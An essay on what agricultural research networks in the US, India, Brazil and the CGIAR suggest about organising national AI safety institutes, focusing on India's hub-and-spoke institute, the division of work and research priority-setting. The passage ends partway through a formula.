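# Lessons from agricultural research networks for organising national AI safety research

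## Agricultural research networks and the AI safety institutes that resemble them

Most governments fund research on crops, livestock and soils, and many spread the work across dozens or hundreds of laboratories and experimental farms in different regions. Some belong to the national government, others to universities or states. A central body, the hub, sets common rules, distributes money and information among them, and may do research itself. Partner laboratories, or spokes, do part of the work but keep their own management. A partner can be a university group, a state research station, an institute or a company.

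Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and study how to make them safer. Britain's institute, the first, works largely through its own staff. India's government chose a hub-and-spoke network from the start, and so took on problems that agricultural administrators know well: which work to keep at the centre, who picks the research topics, how to fund universities it does not control, and how to make results from different laboratories comparable.

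Agricultural research networks have dealt with these problems for more than a century, in rich and poor countries, and economists have measured the results since the 1950s. No AI safety network has run long enough to provide its own evidence. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a handful of very large companies build the leading AI models, while millions of small farms grow the food. Agriculture still probably offers the best available record of governments trying to run research through laboratories they do not own.

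### Why farm research became a network

A single farm is too small to do research. Suppose, with invented figures, that breeding a better wheat costs 2 million dollars and that the new wheat earns a farmer an extra 20 dollars per hectare each year. A farmer with 50 hectares would gain 1,000 dollars a year and need 2,000 years to recover the cost, but 2,000 such farmers sharing the cost would recover it in one year.

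Farmers could in principle pool their money for research, but each would do better by not contributing and copying the results. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so the harvested grain grows into nearly the same plant, and a neighbour who buys a sack of it has the new variety. Findings about sowing dates or fertiliser spread even more easily because using them requires no new seed. Hybrid maize is the well-known exception. Seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less than its parent did, so farmers buy fresh seed every year, and American seed companies have relied on those sales since the 1930s. Where copying was easy, there was little private research and governments paid for the work.

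The same reasoning applies to states. If Iowa pays to develop a better oat, farmers in Illinois will grow it too. Economists call the benefit to places that did not pay for the research a spillover. A state legislature that counts only its own farmers' gains will spend too little on research, which is a reason for national funding.

Agricultural research has to happen in many places because its results depend on local conditions. A variety that does well in one district can fail in the next because the soil is more acid, the rain comes later or a different fungus lives there. A chemist in the capital can establish that wheat needs phosphorus, but how much to spread depends on the field. Somebody has to repeat the experiment locally, preferably somebody who will still be there next season. If results held everywhere, one large national laboratory would be enough, and it would be much easier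 to run. Governments arrived at networks when they tried to pay for research centrally, because of copying and spillovers, and still do the work locally, because of differences in soil and climate.

Much of this seems to apply to AI safety. A hospital or small firm that wants to use a chatbot cannot afford to examine it for hidden faults. A good test is expensive to invent but cheap for others to run once it is published. A model's behaviour also varies with the conditions of use. A safeguard that works in English may fail in a language with little training data, and a model that is reliable on examination questions may be much less so with a nurse's hurried notes. The case for a dispersed network depends heavily on how much local variation matters, which is less settled for AI than for wheat.

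### Four agricultural systems

In the United States, states began setting up agricultural experiment stations before the federal government funded or advised them. Connecticut opened the first in 1875, and other states followed. The Hatch Act of 1887 then offered each state 15,000 dollars a year for a station at its land-grant college, one of the public colleges that states had founded with the proceeds of federal land. The act gave the federal government little power over the stations. The federal commissioner of agriculture could supply forms for recording results, suggest important lines of inquiry and give advice, but the colleges still answered to their states. The act did require every station to publish a bulletin at least once every three months. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 added extension, a public service whose staff take research findings to users and bring users' problems back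 to researchers. The colleges run it, largely through agents who work in the counties, and federal, state and local governments share the cost. The Department of Agriculture also has its own laboratories, which have formed the Agricultural Research Service since 1953. In the early 2020s the service had about 2,000 scientists at some 90 sites. Soybean researchers from a state university and the federal government may therefore work in the same building without either group having authority over the other.

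India's network has a stronger centre. The colonial government founded the Imperial Council of Agricultural Research in 1929, and after independence it was renamed the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR). For decades it mostly made grants. In 1957, with help from the Rockefeller Foundation, it began a coordinated project on maize. In these projects, officially called All India Coordinated Research Projects, many centres follow a common plan for one crop or theme under one coordinator. The maize breeders pooled their material, planted the same trials in different climates and compared the results, and in 1961 the project released its first hybrids. ICAR then set up coordinated projects for other crops and later for subjects such as livestock and farm machinery. In the mid-1960s the government also put the central research institutes under ICAR and appointed a scientist to head it.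 Today ICAR runs more than a hundred institutes itself, and India has more than seventy agricultural universities, most of which answer to state governments. A scientist at a coordinated-project centre therefore answers both to the state university, which employs her, and to the project, whose coordinator and annual meeting decide which trials she plants. ICAR usually pays most of the centre's costs.

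The CGIAR, originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, works across borders. By the late 1960s the Rockefeller and Ford foundations were supporting four international centres, including a rice institute in the Philippines and a maize and wheat centre in Mexico, whose short-stemmed varieties were raising harvests across Asia. The foundations could not meet the growing cost alone, and in 1971 the World Bank and two United Nations agencies helped assemble a wider group of donors. At first the group consisted of a regular meeting, a secretariat at the World Bank and a committee of scientific advisers. Each centre kept its own board and legal identity, and each donor chose which centres to fund. The number of centres rose to eighteen in the 1990s and has since fallen to around fifteen, and successive reforms have tried to strengthen the group's central authority.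 The CGIAR also depends on national programmes such as India's, which test material from its breeders and decide what to release to farmers.

Brazil went furthest towards a single organisation. In 1973 the government replaced the research department inside its agriculture ministry with Embrapa, a state-owned company, which had more freedom than a ministry in hiring and pay. Embrapa sent large numbers of young researchers away for graduate training. It owns more than forty research centres and employs their staff, including some 2,000 researchers. Some centres specialise in a product, such as soybeans, and others in a region, such as the Cerrado, a savannah whose acid soils Brazilian researchers helped to make fit for large-scale farming. State organisations and universities also take part in the national system, but Embrapa can do much of its work without them.

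The four networks differ most in what the hub can make a partner do. In 1971 the CGIAR's donors could influence a centre only by persuading it or withholding money. Embrapa's headquarters can reorganise a centre or change its director. The US federal government and ICAR fall between these two, with ICAR's power over its centres much closer to Embrapa's.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 103.72 billion rupees (somewhat more than a billion dollars) over five years. The mission has seven "pillars", which range from computing power to finance for startups, and one is called Safe & Trusted AI. IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs the mission.

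The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, along with a supply of more than 18,000 graphics processors for Indian users and a call for proposals to build Indian AI models. MeitY's press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), briefly describes the design. The IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute, and academic institutions and private companies would join the hub and take up projects under the safety pillar. The research would draw on Indian datasets and suit India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. The mission had already selected eight projects in a separate call, so some of the partners' work existed before there was a hub to coordinate it, as in the United States in 1887.

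The fuller description came on 9 May 2025, when IndiaAI published a call for partners, with a deadline of 9 June that it later moved to 9 July. It gave the institute four tasks. The first is research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and measurement systems for reducing AI risks. The institute is also to write frameworks and guidelines for governing AI, train the people who will need them, and prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems. This is a broad remit, and testing models is only part of it. The grant-listing site fundsforNGOs gives seven areas in which a partner could offer to help:

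- AI safety research
- legal and ethical frameworks
- data standards
- capacity building
- AI product development
- testing and evaluation
- AI metrology, the science of measuring what AI systems do

Product development is a slightly odd item in a list of safety work, because a laboratory that builds a tool has a stake in how well the tool does in tests.

Nearly any Indian organisation with AI expertise and a working laboratory could apply. IndiaAI listed the Indian Institutes of Technology and other public universities, private colleges with AI programmes, research institutes, government agencies, companies, trusts and startups. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, but several could apply jointly if they specified who would do what. The main restriction was on ownership. According to fundsforNGOs, Indian citizens or people of Indian origin had to hold at least 51 per cent of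 a company's shares, and the company could not be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation. This rule protects the institute's independence, but it excludes the Indian research laboratories of the American companies that make many of the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and so some of the people in India who know those models best.

A successful applicant has to set up a "cell", a dedicated unit inside its own organisation that works for the institute. IndiaAI described the cells as the institute's "decentralised capacity", which carries out a technical mandate the institute assigns. According to Kumar's startup-press article *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, an expert with more than ten years' experience in AI must lead the cell, which needs at least three technical staff, and one person must work at the ministry in New Delhi.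 A cell of the minimum size would have three people or fewer at the partner's own site. Kumar also reported that the partner must meet at least half of the project's total cost from its own resources, may not spend IndiaAI's money on hardware, and faces limits on overheads and travel. The article summarises official guidelines, which may contain exceptions.

Agricultural networks have usually relied on annual meetings and travelling coordinators to keep the centre and its partners informed about each other. The member of each cell who works at the ministry in New Delhi could do this every day, and could also tell colleagues at home what the hub will soon ask for. However, a startup with ten engineers would find it hard to spare one for this role.

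An applicant lists the areas in which it would like to work and sends a detailed proposal for each. The institute, as the hub, then decides each partner's scope of work. According to fundsforNGOs, it considers the partner's expertise, preferred areas and proposals, the composition of the partner's cell, and the institute's own work plan. IndiaAI added that it expected the scope to be "dynamic", changing as the technology changes. For example, a university group that is good at speech recognition might offer to work on testing and on data standards. The institute might ask it to test voice assistants in Tamil and Bengali, assign the data standards to another partner, and a year later move the group to detecting cloned voices.

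Under IndiaAI's rules, an organisation joins first and learns its exact task afterwards, much like a state university that hosts a centre of an ICAR coordinated project. With an ordinary research grant, by contrast, the scientist designs a project, the funder accepts or rejects it, and the scientist largely controls an accepted project until the money runs out. MeitY did not name agricultural research as its model when it announced the institute, and the two arrangements may be alike simply because they address a similar problem in a federal country.

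The two arrangements also differ in funding and control. ICAR usually pays most of the cost of a coordinated-project centre, whereas IndiaAI asks its partners to cover half or more themselves. Scientists from ICAR's centres also attend the meeting that settles the common plan, so they have a say in it. IndiaAI's call describes no such meeting and provides for the institute to allocate the work. A partner would therefore pay a larger share than an ICAR centre does and, under the terms of the call, have less say over the work. Strong universities with other sources of money may not find that attractive, unless the director gives them considerable freedom in practice to choose what they study.

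The hub is also short of money. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, reproduces a budget the ministry gave the committee. It assigns 20.46 crore rupees over five years to the Safe & Trusted AI pillar, which is between 2 and 2.5 million dollars, or about 0.2 per cent of the mission's total. Computing capacity receives 4,563 crore, and even overheads and contingencies receive 102.69 crore, five times as much as safety. The government may provide more for the institute once it exists, and partners' own contributions would add to the total. But the 20.46 crore also has to cover the pillar's research projects, and at this level a hub could employ few people and pay few partners.

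Official accounts differ somewhat on how far the institute has progressed. In February 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau listed it among the new institutions in India's AI governance guidelines. The following month the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already connecting universities, startups, industry and government bodies through the hub-and-spoke model. Yet IndiaAI's job notice, *Director*, invited applications until 2 June 2026 for a contract post in New Delhi to run the institute. The director is to finalise the institute's scope of work and put the hub-and-spoke model into operation by establishing partnerships with universities, startups, industry, civil society and ministries. A year after the call for partners, the institute's work and its partners therefore remained at least partly undecided.

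On 29 July 2026 a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, gave parliament a written reply on the mission's progress, and the news agency ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reported that the institute was still being established. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that on 7 October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told a conference in New Delhi that thirteen projects were in place under the safety pillar and that the mission meant to add more once the institute was formally constituted. As of early December 2026 there was no sign in the news that this had happened. India therefore has a published design and a set of funded projects, but most of the network that would join them does not yet exist.

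The same article quoted Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, a likely partner that holds one of the first eight projects. He complained that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark. Twenty months had then passed since the minister's announcement, which is not long by agricultural standards, as the maize project needed four years to release its hybrids. But AI developers replace their leading models several times in four years, while maize remained the same plant, so a benchmark that arrives late may no longer be of much use.

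### An example institute

India's institute has too little money and too short a history to illustrate the effects of a network's choices with figures, so this section uses an invented one, the example institute, which does not represent any particular country. It has 40 million dollars a year, more than eighty times the annual average for India's safety pillar. It spends 16 million on a hub of 60 people and gives 24 million to 12 partner laboratories, eight at universities and four at startups.

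The hub's share is about 267,000 dollars per person, which has to cover salaries, computing, offices and travel. Dividing the rest equally would give each partner 2 million dollars, enough for perhaps eight or ten researchers and their computing, though the hub does not have to divide it equally. The universities employ their own researchers and the startups have investors to satisfy, so the institute's director can give orders to only 60 of the people working on its programme, those on the hub's payroll.

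## Deciding what the hub does and what partner laboratories do

Economists who study agricultural research argue that one laboratory should do work for everybody if the work has large fixed costs and its results hold almost everywhere. They argue that work whose results depend on local conditions has to be done locally. A wheat genetics laboratory costs about the same whether it serves one state or twenty, so a country needs very few. A trial of sowing dates, whose results depend on local conditions, needs little more than a field and a technician.

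Most work falls between these two, and a partner laboratory usually has a cheaper option than original research. *Efficiency of research investments in the presence of international spillovers* (Maredia and Byerlee, 2000) describes three levels of effort, taken from earlier work by Evenson and Binswanger. A country can screen varieties that others have bred and release the best ones, modify such varieties for its own conditions, or import the underlying science and use it to develop its own technology. Each level needs more scientists than the one before, so a network has to judge how much extra benefit they would bring.

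### Wheat programmes too small to breed wheat

Maredia and Byerlee answered this for wheat with yield trials that CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat centre in Mexico, had organised in many countries. They sorted the results into seven kinds of growing environment, such as irrigated land or acid soils. Among varieties from national programmes, those bred for an environment (its "home varieties") nearly always did best there, beating varieties bred for the three most similar environments by about 6 per cent on average. But the best group of CIMMYT varieties yielded 11 per cent more than the home varieties on irrigated land and 13 per cent more in high-rainfall areas. Home varieties did not beat that group by more than about 2 per cent in any environment.

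A typical wheat testing programme in a developing country had two scientists and took five years to release its first variety, while a breeding programme had five scientists and took twelve years. At the median cost of 20,000 dollars per scientist, testing cost 40,000 dollars a year and breeding cost 100,000. Testing paid for itself once the new varieties affected 20,000 tonnes of wheat a year. Breeding became the better choice at 100,000 tonnes if the country could borrow varieties only from other national programmes, and at 275,000 tonnes if it could also borrow them from CIMMYT.

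By this standard, 28 of 69 wheat programmes in 35 developing countries were spending too much. Nine would lose money at their current size, and these had about 90 scientists per million tonnes of wheat, compared with two in the efficient programmes. The other 19 earned a satisfactory return but would have earned more by only testing existing varieties. An ordinary review would probably have approved those 19 because it would have compared breeding with doing nothing. Maredia and Byerlee blame the overspending partly on national pride and partly on a reward system that gives breeders credit for new varieties but little for choosing well among existing ones. AI researchers face much the same incentive, since a careful rerun of somebody else's benchmark is often harder to publish than a new benchmark.

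The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. They doubled when farmers took eleven years instead of five to adopt a variety fully, and fell by more than 30 per cent when locally bred wheat earned a 10 per cent price premium. The calculation also assumes that foreign varieties will keep arriving free, which the paper acknowledges was doubtful even then because donors were cutting the international centres' budgets. Wheat varieties are also easier to borrow than those of most other crops, because growing conditions and tastes vary less.

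India's coordinated wheat project shows how borrowed varieties can make a breeding programme look more productive than it is. *Linking technical change to research effort* (Traxler and Byerlee, 2001) studied the project's 20 breeding programmes, which worked at 50 experiment stations and together returned 55 per cent a year. When each region's gains were credited to the local programme, most programmes appeared to earn good returns. But when Traxler and Byerlee used records of what farmers planted in 1990–91 to credit each variety to the programme that had bred it, eight programmes had negative returns. The programme for irrigated wheat sown on time in the north-east had appeared to earn 49 per cent a year, but all the identifiable varieties in its area came from the north-west or from CIMMYT. Two programmes, its north-western counterpart and the national institute in New Delhi, produced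 more than 75 per cent of the country's benefits with 22 per cent of the resources.

The case for closing most of the stations is weaker than these results suggest. The method does not count a station's useful work in testing another programme's variety and finding that it suits local farmers. Four-fifths of the national institute's benefits also went to the irrigated north-west, so the two strong programmes largely served the same farmers. On 56 per cent of the land without irrigation, and 78 per cent of the land under durum wheat, farmers still grew varieties from before 1976. More money for the two strong programmes would probably have improved wheat further for the irrigated north-west, but the growers whom nobody had reached needed a programme specifically assigned to reach them.

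### Who should pay and where the work should happen

The case for national funding does not show that the national government should do the research itself, and American evidence helps to separate the two questions. In *Economic benefits from research*, Evenson, Waggoner and Ruttan (1979) estimated that public agricultural research returned around 50 per cent a year, and they thought a return that high meant the country was spending too little on it. Ruttan (1980) gave the detailed estimates in *Agricultural Research and the Future of American Agriculture*, relating farm productivity in 48 states over 23 years to earlier research spending.

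Between 1948 and 1971, Southern and Western states kept about 67 per cent of the gains from the research they paid for that was aimed directly at new technology, such as plant breeding. Northern states kept 43 per cent. The rest went to other states with similar soils and climates. For more basic research, such as genetics and plant physiology, the state that paid kept only 32 per cent. State legislatures therefore have the least reason to fund basic research, so the case for national funding is strongest there.

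The same estimates support doing the work in many places. States that placed more of their technology research at local substations got more productivity from it, although they may have built substations where they already expected good results, so the estimate does not prove that substations caused the gain. Basic research had no significant effect by itself and raised productivity only by making applied research more productive. Evenson, Waggoner and Ruttan thought that the state stations had succeeded partly because they kept basic and applied researchers close to each other and to farmers. These findings are a reason not to move all the basic scientists to a headquarters where they have no contact with people who have practical problems to solve.

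### Embrapa's dispersed laboratories

The strongest evidence for dispersal comes from Brazil. In *Public R&D Meets Economic Development*, Akerman, Moscona and colleagues (2026) studied how Embrapa's centres affected farming between the 1960s and the 2000s. Embrapa chose its sites deliberately, so simply comparing districts with and without a centre would mislead. The researchers therefore measured how closely each municipality's climate, terrain and soil resembled those around the most similar centre then open. As Embrapa opened more centres, this resemblance increased much more in some municipalities, including many far from any laboratory, than in others.

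Agricultural output per hectare rose most where the resemblance had increased most. The effect appeared only in the crops Embrapa worked on, and only after the centres opened. As a further check, the analysis was repeated with other plausible opening dates and sites, and almost none of these invented histories produced an effect as large as the real one.

They then used a model to estimate that Embrapa raised Brazil's agricultural productivity by 110 per cent and produced benefits worth 17 times its costs. Spending the same budget on one large centre in Rio de Janeiro, where agricultural research was concentrated before the 1970s, would have raised productivity by 31 per cent. The benefits would have been 4.7 times the costs, though this ratio is so uncertain that it could be zero. A single centre at an average Embrapa site would also have produced less than half of the actual gain, so Rio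 was not an unusually bad choice. Extra staff mattered much less than location, since 10 per cent more researchers at every centre raises productivity by only about 0.9 per cent in the model.

Local testing may explain why the wheat study seems to contradict this result. One centre in Mexico, CIMMYT, bred varieties that did well nearly everywhere, but it tested its material with national programmes in many countries before anyone released it. The single Brazilian centre was only simulated, and the simulation assumes that its results would lose value with ecological distance just as the real centres' results did. A centre in Rio with trial plots all over Brazil might have done much better. The two studies together make a strong case for local testing and a weaker one for doing all the original research locally.

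Dispersing researchers also has a drawback, because they often do better work near each other. Akerman and colleagues found that Embrapa more than made up for this. Scientists became more productive when they joined it, especially in remote regions. Akerman and colleagues caution that clustering may have larger advantages in fields such as computer science, which could favour a few hubs. AI safety is such a field, so it would be rash to assume the Brazilian result applies.

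A network can also make its laboratories too small. Jin, Rozelle and colleagues (2003), in *Economies of Scale and Scope*, examined 46 wheat and maize breeding institutes in northern China from 1981 to 2000 and found that larger ones produced varieties at a much lower cost. Costs were also lower where breeders had more education and more access to outside breeding material. Jin and colleagues report that earlier studies had mixed results. One, of 108 American federal stations, found that average costs fell with size and then rose again. Another, by Byerlee and Traxler, found diminishing returns to size across countries but strong economies of size among India's wheat stations. Neither study allowed for the years between spending money and getting a variety, so the Chinese estimates are probably the better guide. They suggest that a hub with a fixed budget should be wary of adding partners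 if each addition makes the others smaller.

### The break-even rule

The wheat calculation reduces to a rule that a research director can use on the back of an envelope. Original research at a partner beats testing and adapting other people's results only if

extra gain × value at stake > extra cost.

The value at stake is the yearly worth of whatever the research could improve, such as a region's wheat harvest. The extra gain is the improvement over what borrowed results would achieve, as a share of that value. The extra cost is the difference in yearly cost between the two programmes.

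Suppose hospitals in one region gain 200 million dollars a year from AI systems that summarise patients' notes. A university partner in the example institute could adapt a published test of such systems to the local language and medical forms for 0.5 million dollars a year, or design a new test for 2 million. The partner expects the new test to catch more faults and so protect an extra 0.5 per cent of the hospitals' gain. That is worth 1 million dollars a year, which is less than the extra 1.5 million the new test would cost. The new test would be worth the extra cost only if it protected more than an extra 0.75 per cent, or if the hospitals' gain were more than 300 million dollars a year.

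If hospitals in two other regions of the same size could use the new test equally well, the value at stake would be 600 million and the gain 3 million, so the project would clearly be worth doing. But a university that answers only to its own region would still count a gain of only 1 million and refuse. The hub should therefore calculate the value for everyone who could use the result, and be ready to pay when a partner calculates that its own costs would exceed its benefits.

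If designing a new AI test takes a year longer than adapting an old one, the value at stake may have shrunk by the time the new test is ready. The delay favours adaptation, unless the new test will also work on later models.

The extra gain from local development is hard to estimate. For wheat, CIMMYT's trials provided the figure. A hub for AI safety could get a rough figure by asking three or four partners to build local tests, then running those tests and a translated common test on the same models. If the local tests find few faults that the common test misses, the other partners should adapt the common test. This might cost the example institute a few million dollars, which is a lot for one experiment but less than paying twelve laboratories to design unnecessary tests.

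### Applying the test to AI safety work

The hub should test models before their release. A developer has to trust the testers, negotiate terms and set up secure access, and most of this effort is the same for one model as for ten. Each additional laboratory with access is also a place from which the model or its secrets could leak. The hub should also run tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the test questions themselves can be dangerous.

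Secure computing also has high fixed costs, mainly for guarded premises, vetted staff and constant monitoring. Partners can still use it if the hub lets them log in remotely or send staff to work there. For ordinary computing, a university can rent processors by the hour, so the hub has little reason to own the machines, though it may be able to negotiate a better price.

Evaluations by language and by sector (medicine, courts, schools) are the nearest equivalent to field trials. Partners should do this work, using software from the hub so that they don't each have to write their own. For most languages, they should probably start with the equivalent of a two-scientist testing programme, in which native speakers adapt a common test and report where it fails.

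Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, hardly depends on place. A method that works in Toronto should work in Chennai, so there is no point in every partner having its own small group. One or two large groups would be enough, and they need not be at the hub. Much of the work can be done on models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and the best researchers may prefer to stay at a university. The American evidence suggests keeping these groups in regular contact with the people who run tests.

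Theoretical work, such as proofs about when one AI system can reliably supervise another, needs even less equipment. The results benefit every country, so each has only a weak incentive to fund the work, but mathematicians can do it anywhere. It is well suited to being funded nationally and done in universities.

At the example institute, the 60 people at the hub might handle access to unreleased models, secure computing and shared software. Two university groups could receive 4 million dollars each for interpretability and theory. The other ten partners would share 16 million, or 1.6 million each, for evaluations in particular languages and sectors. Equal grants of 2 million would be easier to justify to the partners, but they would probably leave the interpretability groups too small.

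### How national institutes divide the work

Governments have divided the work in very different ways. The table gives the arrangements as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Country | Central body | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, inside the science and technology ministry | Its own technical staff, with grants to outside researchers |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the national standards institute (NIST) | A small staff, working with other federal agencies and companies |
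| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, inside the innovation ministry | University researchers funded through the research organisation CIFAR, and the National Research Council |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, based on a research centre at Nanyang Technological University | University researchers, with government agencies |
| France | INESIA, which the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer | Four existing public bodies for cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital regulation |
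| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, inside a state electronics research institute (ETRI) | Its own staff and a consortium of companies, universities and institutes |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, inside a public information-technology agency (IPA) | A secretariat that coordinates ministries and public research bodies |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Existing universities, laboratories and state institutes |

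Britain comes closest to dividing the work according to the economic test. The institute's own staff test frontier models, and it sends the more theoretical work to others. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with Canadian, philanthropic and corporate partners. The fund offered outside researchers up to £1 million each for work on keeping AI systems under human control.

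France and China built networks with very small hubs, like the CGIAR in 1971. Such networks are cheap and quick to set up, and France's four bodies already had their own staff and duties. But a coordinator without researchers may struggle to judge its partners' work or to tell a developer what a test requires. The USDA Economic Research Service gives a related reason why the American government runs its own agricultural laboratories as well as funding the states'. The state system depends on coordination between regions, which national programme leaders in the department provide. A hub probably needs some scientists of its own even if partners do most of the science.

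The size of the country also matters. Huffman and Just, in *The Organization of Agricultural Research in Western Developed Countries*, conclude that large countries with decentralised public support for research and a mix of public and private money seem best placed for the future. Putting the institute in one university would make little sense for India, but it is reasonable for Singapore, where no partner would be more than an hour away and the local conditions the institute cares about, mainly several languages in one city, are close at hand.

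### Access to unreleased models

The British and American institutes owe much of their importance to access that companies gave them voluntarily. In August 2024 the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks. That autumn the two institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

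By 2025 OpenAI was giving British testers unpublished details of its safeguards, and versions of its models without some of those safeguards, so that they could look for weak points in each layer. American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. A company seems unlikely to share this much with twelve university departments at once.

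Partner laboratories can still contribute to this work. A partner can write a test and send it to the hub, whose staff run it on the unreleased model and return the results the developer allows them to share. A partner's researcher can also spend some months at the hub under its security rules. The Indian plan to post one member of each cell to New Delhi would make this easier. Sending a test costs less and exposes less of the model, but the partner cannot ask further questions about an odd answer, and testers often find faults that way.

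Most governments have less to offer a developer than the British or American government does, and may not get comparable access. The wheat study's advice to borrow is attractive for them. They can wait for others to publish results on a new model and spend their own money on testing it in local languages and uses once it is on sale. The danger is in assuming that the borrowed results will keep coming, which Maredia and Byerlee worried about. In June 2025 the American government renamed its institute and turned it towards national security and the competitiveness of American companies, and no other country had a say in that. Agreements between institutes to share results would help, as would having a few testers at the hub who could run the most important tests if the foreign results stopped.

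## Choosing research problems and assigning them

After a hub has decided which kinds of work to leave to its partners, someone still has to decide what each laboratory will study next year. Agricultural networks have given that decision to the scientists who do the research, the directors of the research stations, or the farmers who fund it.

### The Indian group meeting

In India's coordinated projects, scientists decide the research programme at an annual group meeting. ICAR-Central Rice Research Institute's *61st Annual Rice Group Meeting* gives the timetable for the rice project's April 2026 meeting. The centres present their results online about a week beforehand. On the first day, breeders, agronomists and other specialists meet in separate groups to review progress and discuss the next season's trials. On the second day, a committee considers new varieties. On the third, scientists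 in each discipline review the year's results and settle the programme. A plenary session issues the final recommendations on the fourth day.

ICAR-Indian Institute of Rice Research's *Draft Proceedings of 57th Annual Rice Group Meetings* (2022) show the decisions in detail. About 150 breeders met online to review 37 trials of irrigated rice, which 115 centres had run the year before, 73 of them without project funding. The trials compared more than 1,000 varieties and hybrids. Scientists presented each trial's results, and the meeting decided whether an entry should move up to the next stage of testing, repeat a year or drop out.

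The agronomists did the same for trials of growing methods. They revised the treatments, then assigned trials to centres based on the centres' own requests, which totalled 252 plantings for the coming year. The resulting table named the centres for each trial, so a scientist could see what she had to plant and who else was planting it. Nine centres, for example, would compare ways of saving irrigation water.

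The meeting drops varieties readily. In that year's first-stage trial of basmati, the aromatic long-grained rice, no entry was good enough to advance. Ending a whole trial seems to be harder. The groups for agronomy, soil science and plant physiology decided the future of 25 trials and ended two. The next season's list still includes one of those two, a search for varieties that compete well with weeds, and names five centres for it. That may be an error in a draft, but trials are largely judged by the people who run them, who have little reason to end them.

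Relying on requests also leaves gaps. A trial of sorghum in rice fallows, fields left empty after the rice harvest, attracted only two centres. Four years later, ICAR's director general told the rice meeting that fallows remained a significant concern and that institutions should tackle research gaps together (ICAR, 2026).

A common plan can also apply one rule to different conditions. Yields on rainfed land vary so much from plot to plot that a new variety needs a large lead for the difference to be statistically significant. A scientist at the Cuttack institute complained that the project's significance test was rejecting many superior rainfed entries, and proposed accepting any that beat the best existing variety by 5 per cent. Above all, a rice meeting compares rice projects only with each other, so nobody there can decide that the money would do more good in lentil research.

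### American multistate projects

American stations have much more freedom. NIFA's *The Hatch Act of 1887*, a guidance page from the federal agency that distributes the money, lists permitted subjects ranging from soil conservation to family life. The problems may be local, state, regional or national, so a station director could comply fully while ignoring every problem that crosses a state border.

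The Research and Marketing Act of 1946 set aside up to a quarter of the new money it authorised for state agricultural experiment stations for problems that concerned more than one state. Scientists at several stations would draft a joint project, and each station would say what it could contribute. The station directors elected a "Committee of Nine", which recommended projects to the secretary of agriculture, who had the final say. Congress changed the rules in 1998, and regional associations of directors now review the projects. One long-running project, NC-140, has compared rootstocks for fruit trees since the 1970s by planting the same ones in many states and Canadian provinces.

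Everyone in such a project chose to join it, which probably helps to keep it going. But even an important problem gets no project unless a group of scientists proposes one, and the committee could not order anyone to start one. Directors who review each other's proposals also have some reason to be lenient. In AI safety, the neglected work would probably be dull, such as rerunning last year's tests on every new model.

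### Australian farmers' levies

Australian farmers pay for much of their research through compulsory levies on what they sell. Grain growers pay about 1 per cent of the sale value. The government matches the industry's research spending, normally up to 0.5 per cent of the value of its output. Fifteen rural research and development corporations, most serving a single industry, choose the problems and buy most of the research from universities, state departments and the national science agency. The grains corporation takes advice from regional panels of growers and researchers. Wool growers vote every three years on the size of their levy.

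A corporation that ignores its farmers' problems can therefore lose income, a threat that neither the Indian nor the American scientists face. The levies work badly for problems that don't belong to a single industry, such as the health of a river, and for young industries with little output to tax. In 2011 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended a separate organisation to fund research across industries, but the government did not create one.

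A similar levy for AI safety research would have to be designed carefully with regard to who pays. Farmers use the research and bear the loss when a crop fails, so hospitals and banks that use AI resemble them more than AI developers do. If developers paid the levy and had as much say over spending as farmers do, they would be choosing which faults in their own systems to study.

### Putting numbers on the choice

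None of these procedures requires calculating what a problem is worth. *Science Under Scarcity* (Alston, Norton and Pardey, 1995) explains how to do this, with methods ranging from simple scoring to mathematical programming.

In a scoring model, experts score each candidate project on criteria such as likely benefit and chance of success, and the director takes a weighted sum of the scores. This is cheap, but adding the scores can mislead, because a project with a huge possible benefit and no chance of success is worth nothing yet still scores high on benefit. Mathematical programming searches for the best combination of projects within limits on money and staff, but it needs far more data than scoring does.

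The congruence rule needs almost none:

share of research money = share of output value.

Under one rule for dividing research money, rice gets half the crop research budget if it makes up half the value of a country's crops. The rule is exactly right in one special case, when each doubling of research on a product cuts its production costs by the same further percentage for every product. The return on the last dollar spent on a product is then proportional to the value of its output divided by its research budget. The rule makes that ratio equal for all products, so moving money between them cannot raise the total gain.

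In practice, some problems are easier than others, and for some a country can borrow foreign results. A crop that nobody grows yet would also get no money under the rule. In 1973, Embrapa would have had almost no money for soybeans in the Cerrado, which later became one of Brazil's great successes. The rule is probably best used as a starting point, with an explanation for every large departure.

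The economic-surplus method estimates what a successful project would earn. For a small open economy, whose farmers sell at a world price they cannot influence, the yearly gain is

P × Q × K × (1 + 0.5 × K × e),

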